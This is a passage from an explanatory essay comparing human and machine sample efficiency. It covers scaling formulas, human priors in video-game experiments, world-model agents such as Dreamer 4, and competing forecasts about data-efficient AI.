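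The formula may be too optimistic about very large models, because it predicts that a larger model always does better, while real networks can overfit. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) add a penalty that grows with the number of parameters and shrinks as the amount of distinct data rises. Their formula implies that each dataset has a best model size. Beyond that size, the lowest achievable loss rises toward that of a network that has learned nothing. In a small test with 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the best size was about 250,000 parameters. Their formula predicted held-out results better than five rival formulas in 16 of 18 comparisons. If their formula holds at larger scales, enlarging a current model to the size of a brain and training it on only as much text as a child encounters would make it worse.

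But such a fit describes only one way of training, as Bryant and Liu acknowledge. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) criticises their work and similar studies for keeping the training settings fixed as models grow, which leads to poor recommendations. In small experiments, stronger weight decay and ensembles have cut the text needed about fivefold. The formula does not cover this saving, which comes from better training, so other training methods could exceed the tenfold limit.

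*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training an enormous network on a small, varied and carefully filtered dataset, with a very high learning rate. The high rate would make each update large, which would keep knocking the network out of solutions that rely on memorised details until it settled into one that generalises well. The network would perform poorly until late in training and remember few specifics. The essay compares this forgetfulness to people's poor memory for text and for their own early childhood. Its stated confidence in the idea is "unlikely".

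When readers debated the proposal on LessWrong in 2026, one argued that a well-regularised network learns to generalise smoothly without a huge surplus of parameters. Another raised Patel's tenfold limit. Gwern replied that the Chinchilla law describes the most compute-efficient way to train one older kind of transformer, so it gives only a loose lower bound on how efficient other methods could be. Gwern's point is correct, but it isn't evidence that the proposed method works. The essay also raises a difficulty for any explanation based on size, because if very large networks need few examples, it is odd that children take so many years to develop.

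An experiment at this scale would need relatively little compute. One pass over 125 million tokens with 100 trillion parameters would take about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, and even 1,000 passes would take only 15% of the compute used for Grok 4. Memory would be a bigger problem, because the parameters alone would fill 200 terabytes at 16 bits each. The essay suggests starting with models of several trillion parameters and testing them on arithmetic, small images and inputs designed to fool them.

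The formula is also hard to apply to people because it compares learners by their loss, and people are poor at predicting the next token. Even GPT-2 seems to do it better. According to one answer in the LessWrong discussion *How does the human brain compare to deep learning on sample efficiency?*, language models solve the wrong problem extremely well and learn to talk sensibly as a side effect. A system trained directly to talk sensibly might then need much less text. This is plausible, but it leaves open how to turn "talking sensibly" into a training signal as plentiful as next-token prediction.

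### What people already know

Someone who picks up a new task quickly has usually spent years learning related things. The disguised-game experiment that Knoche cites, from *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018), also measured how much each kind of knowledge helps. About 120 people played each version, and nobody told them the goal, which was to collect a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy.

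| What the new graphics hid | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| What each object is | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Which surfaces a player can walk on or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| What the objects are and where they are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these clues | 20 | 40 |

The last row probably understates the difficulty, because many players gave up and the time limit was 30 minutes. The most general expectations mattered most, for example that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. Infants show signs of both by about five months of age, long before they can quickly recognise particular objects.

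The comparison with a reinforcement-learning program supports Knoche's argument about prior knowledge less strongly. In the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal graphics and 6,500 with the disguised graphics, while the program needed about 4 million with either. Disguising the game reduced the ratio of the program's key presses to people's from about 1,300 to about 600.

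The players still knew a lot that could help them, including that things fall, that the left arrow key moves a character left and that games have goals. When Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys in the larger game, they struggled to finish it themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. The program was also much less efficient than later ones. The study shows that prior knowledge can speed up learning at least elevenfold, but not how much of the remaining advantage comes from knowledge the players could still use.

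A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times as much data as a teenager takes in, even counting the 16 years before the teenager starts driving. Byrnes argues that the comparison is fair once it includes those years. He thinks that if a known general-purpose algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours after spending 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, somebody would have used it, because that would be far easier than what the car companies did.

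Knoche replies that the driving model has to fit on a small computer in the car, which limits it to a tiny fraction of the brain's size. He gives about a 60% chance that a much larger model, trained with methods close to existing ones, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years is less total experience than a teenager has. No one has run this experiment.

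People can also choose what to learn. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion points out that, at least for simple tasks, a learner who asks a teacher questions can need far fewer examples than one who passively receives data. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* casts doubt on how much this explains, because children often choose badly. They watch the same video hundreds of times, and Gwern once spent weeks making Mario jump into the first pit to hear the sound effect.

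### Practice in the imagination

A learner can also get more from each experience by practising mentally. In model-based reinforcement learning, a system first learns a world model, which predicts what will happen after each possible action. It can then try out actions in the world model instead of in the real environment.

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to video games and simulated robots. Before each move, the program samples several actions, predicts their consequences and concentrates on the most promising ones. It also reviews old experiences with its latest world model, so it can learn something new from the same recorded move several times. It learned from only 50,000 to 200,000 real actions per task. By Knoche's count, it beat the human score in 15 of 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours' play. It did worst in games that rarely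 reward the player and require long exploration. In Private Eye, one of these games, it scored about 100 points, compared with about 70,000 for people.

Minecraft is harder, because finding a diamond takes a long series of steps. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), a program called DreamerV3 learned to do it from scratch within 100 million actions, or about 58 days of play at 20 actions a second. Its successor, Dreamer 4, trained without playing the game itself. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) gave it 2,541 hours of recorded human play, from which it learned to simulate Minecraft. It then practised inside the simulation.

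When Dreamer 4 finally played the game, it found diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 one-hour games and made an iron pickaxe in 29%. An earlier agent from OpenAI had learned from 270,000 hours of video, about 100 times as much as Dreamer 4, and rarely got beyond making sticks. An agent built on Gemma 3, a Google model pretrained on text and images, made the pickaxe in 11% of games. For this task, learning to predict the game was more useful than broad knowledge from the web. Experienced players find a diamond in about 20 minutes on average, although they too have practised.

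Hafner and colleagues also tested how much of the video needs a record of the player's key presses and mouse movements. With records for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the simulation predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as with all of them, so most of what it learned came from the video alone. If that holds outside games, a system could learn how things behave from ordinary web video and would need only a small amount of labelled data to connect this knowledge to actions.

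Byrnes objects to counting such systems as efficient learners in a comparison with people. His example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered board games by playing tens of millions of games against itself. Even if it could have learned the rules from 100 real games and simulated the rest, he says, the total number of games would still be an important fact about how it learns. A person who replays a chess game mentally pays little attention to anything else, so imagined practice takes time away from real experience. A program doesn't have this limit and can run as many simulations as its developers can afford.

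That is a good reason not to treat Dreamer 4 as evidence that machines learn as people do. It matters less to a developer short of data, since imagined practice needs only compute. Language models can already practise mathematics and programming without a world model, because real attempts are easy to test. World models would help more where real attempts are slow, expensive or dangerous, as in robotics. Like synthetic text, they could not add facts that nobody had recorded, and they would pass on their own errors.

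### Learning a new skill after pretraining

Patel argues that prior knowledge can't be the only reason people learn quickly, because models still learn new skills slowly after pretraining has given them broad knowledge. An educated person can learn a new programming language without "100 different professors", but developers hire at least hundreds of experts to write example answers and marking schemes for each skill they want a model to have. The model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

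This is the best argument against explaining the whole gap by prior knowledge, but the evidence for it is indirect. Patel points to job advertisements from companies that supply training data, such as one for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files. The advertisements show how much data companies buy, which may be far more than a model needs to match one competent employee. A company selling a model to millions of customers also wants it to handle nearly every document they have. Testing the claim properly would require teaching the same new skill to people and to a pretrained model and counting the examples each needed to reach the same standard.

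Models can learn quickly from a prompt. Knoche points out that a model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once, and *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* cites a test in which models learned to translate an unfamiliar language from a single grammar book. This kind of learning takes very little text, but it depends on pretraining, which used trillions of tokens.

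Direct comparisons still tend to favour people. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) used a game in which players see one or more numbers that fit a hidden rule and judge which other numbers fit it. People's guesses were close to those of an ideal statistical reasoner after one example, while a GPT model needed four to come equally close. The study measured agreement with one theory of good reasoning, so it doesn't directly show whether people or the model were right more often.

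In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), people and models chose their own goals while learning the rules of an alchemy game. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B did better on average than people during the learning phase. In the later test, most models did worse than people, and the scores of GPT-5 and Qwen3 fell especially far. They had apparently learned to score well without learning rules they could apply afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved substantially when the same task had more meaningful wording.

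*Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026) tested agents that learned from instructional videos without changing their parameters. The agents became more accurate as they watched more videos but remained less accurate than a small human comparison group. People often needed only one good video because they could recognise the same underlying idea in different presentations. The researchers warn that the human group was too small to represent people in general. All three studies tested particular models on narrow tasks, and newer models may do better.

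Patel and Knoche may both be right, because what a model learns from a prompt does not last. A model can pick up a skill from a few pages in its prompt and still need thousands of examples to make that skill permanent. A method that turned prompt learning into lasting knowledge would reduce the demand for expert-made tasks more than the demand for pretraining text, because the model would still need broad knowledge from pretraining to learn well from a prompt.

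### Different conclusions from the same gap

Byrnes expects that someone will eventually discover a much better learning algorithm. He guesses that human-level AI will then need roughly one consumer gaming chip, even for training. He bases this mainly on how much computation he thinks the brain performs, and less on the brain's data efficiency. If he is right, text would stop being scarce almost immediately, because the indexed web holds roughly 100 trillion tokens of distinct usable text, as much language as 800,000 children together encounter by age 12.

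Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, sees the same gap as a reason to expect human-level AI much later, and puts the chance of it arriving before the end of 2032 at less than 1 in 1,000. The estimate is this low partly because Bouchard's definition requires an AI to learn from as few examples as a person does, so a system could outperform experts in most jobs and still not qualify. Bouchard's *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists data efficiency among six basic problems on which language models have made no progress. That claim is too strong, given the experiments in which better training matched ordinary results with a fifth of the text or less. But without a larger breakthrough, developers will still need enormous amounts of data, and a shortage of text will matter more each year.

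Byrnes has said that he and Bouchard largely agree, since both think current methods lack something fundamental. They disagree about what will happen once researchers look for it. Human learning shows that efficient learning is possible but not how hard it will be to reproduce, so it can't settle this disagreement.

Knoche attributes most of the gap to prior knowledge, brain size and missing techniques such as world models, and notes that most of the remedies use more compute for each piece of real data. He therefore doubts that training will ever fit on a gaming chip, and estimates that it would take at least 1,000 times as much compute as the best one offers. He also sees no need for a wholly new approach. On this view, developers will gradually need more compute as text runs short. The experiments on reusing text are consistent with this, but the evidence on model size gives it only limited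 support. Even unlimited parameters would cut the text a balanced model needs only about sevenfold, unless the training method changes too.

Developers may not need to match human efficiency. Patel points out that a person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer would never be worth training. Training a model this way can be worthwhile because the company does it once and then uses the model in billions of sessions. Forethought similarly expects poor sample efficiency to slow AI systems that do AI research, but not to stop them. Patel's argument is strongest for common tasks, where many examples already exist or companies can afford to commission them. Patel still expects people to have an advantage in jobs that keep producing problems unlike anything in the training data.
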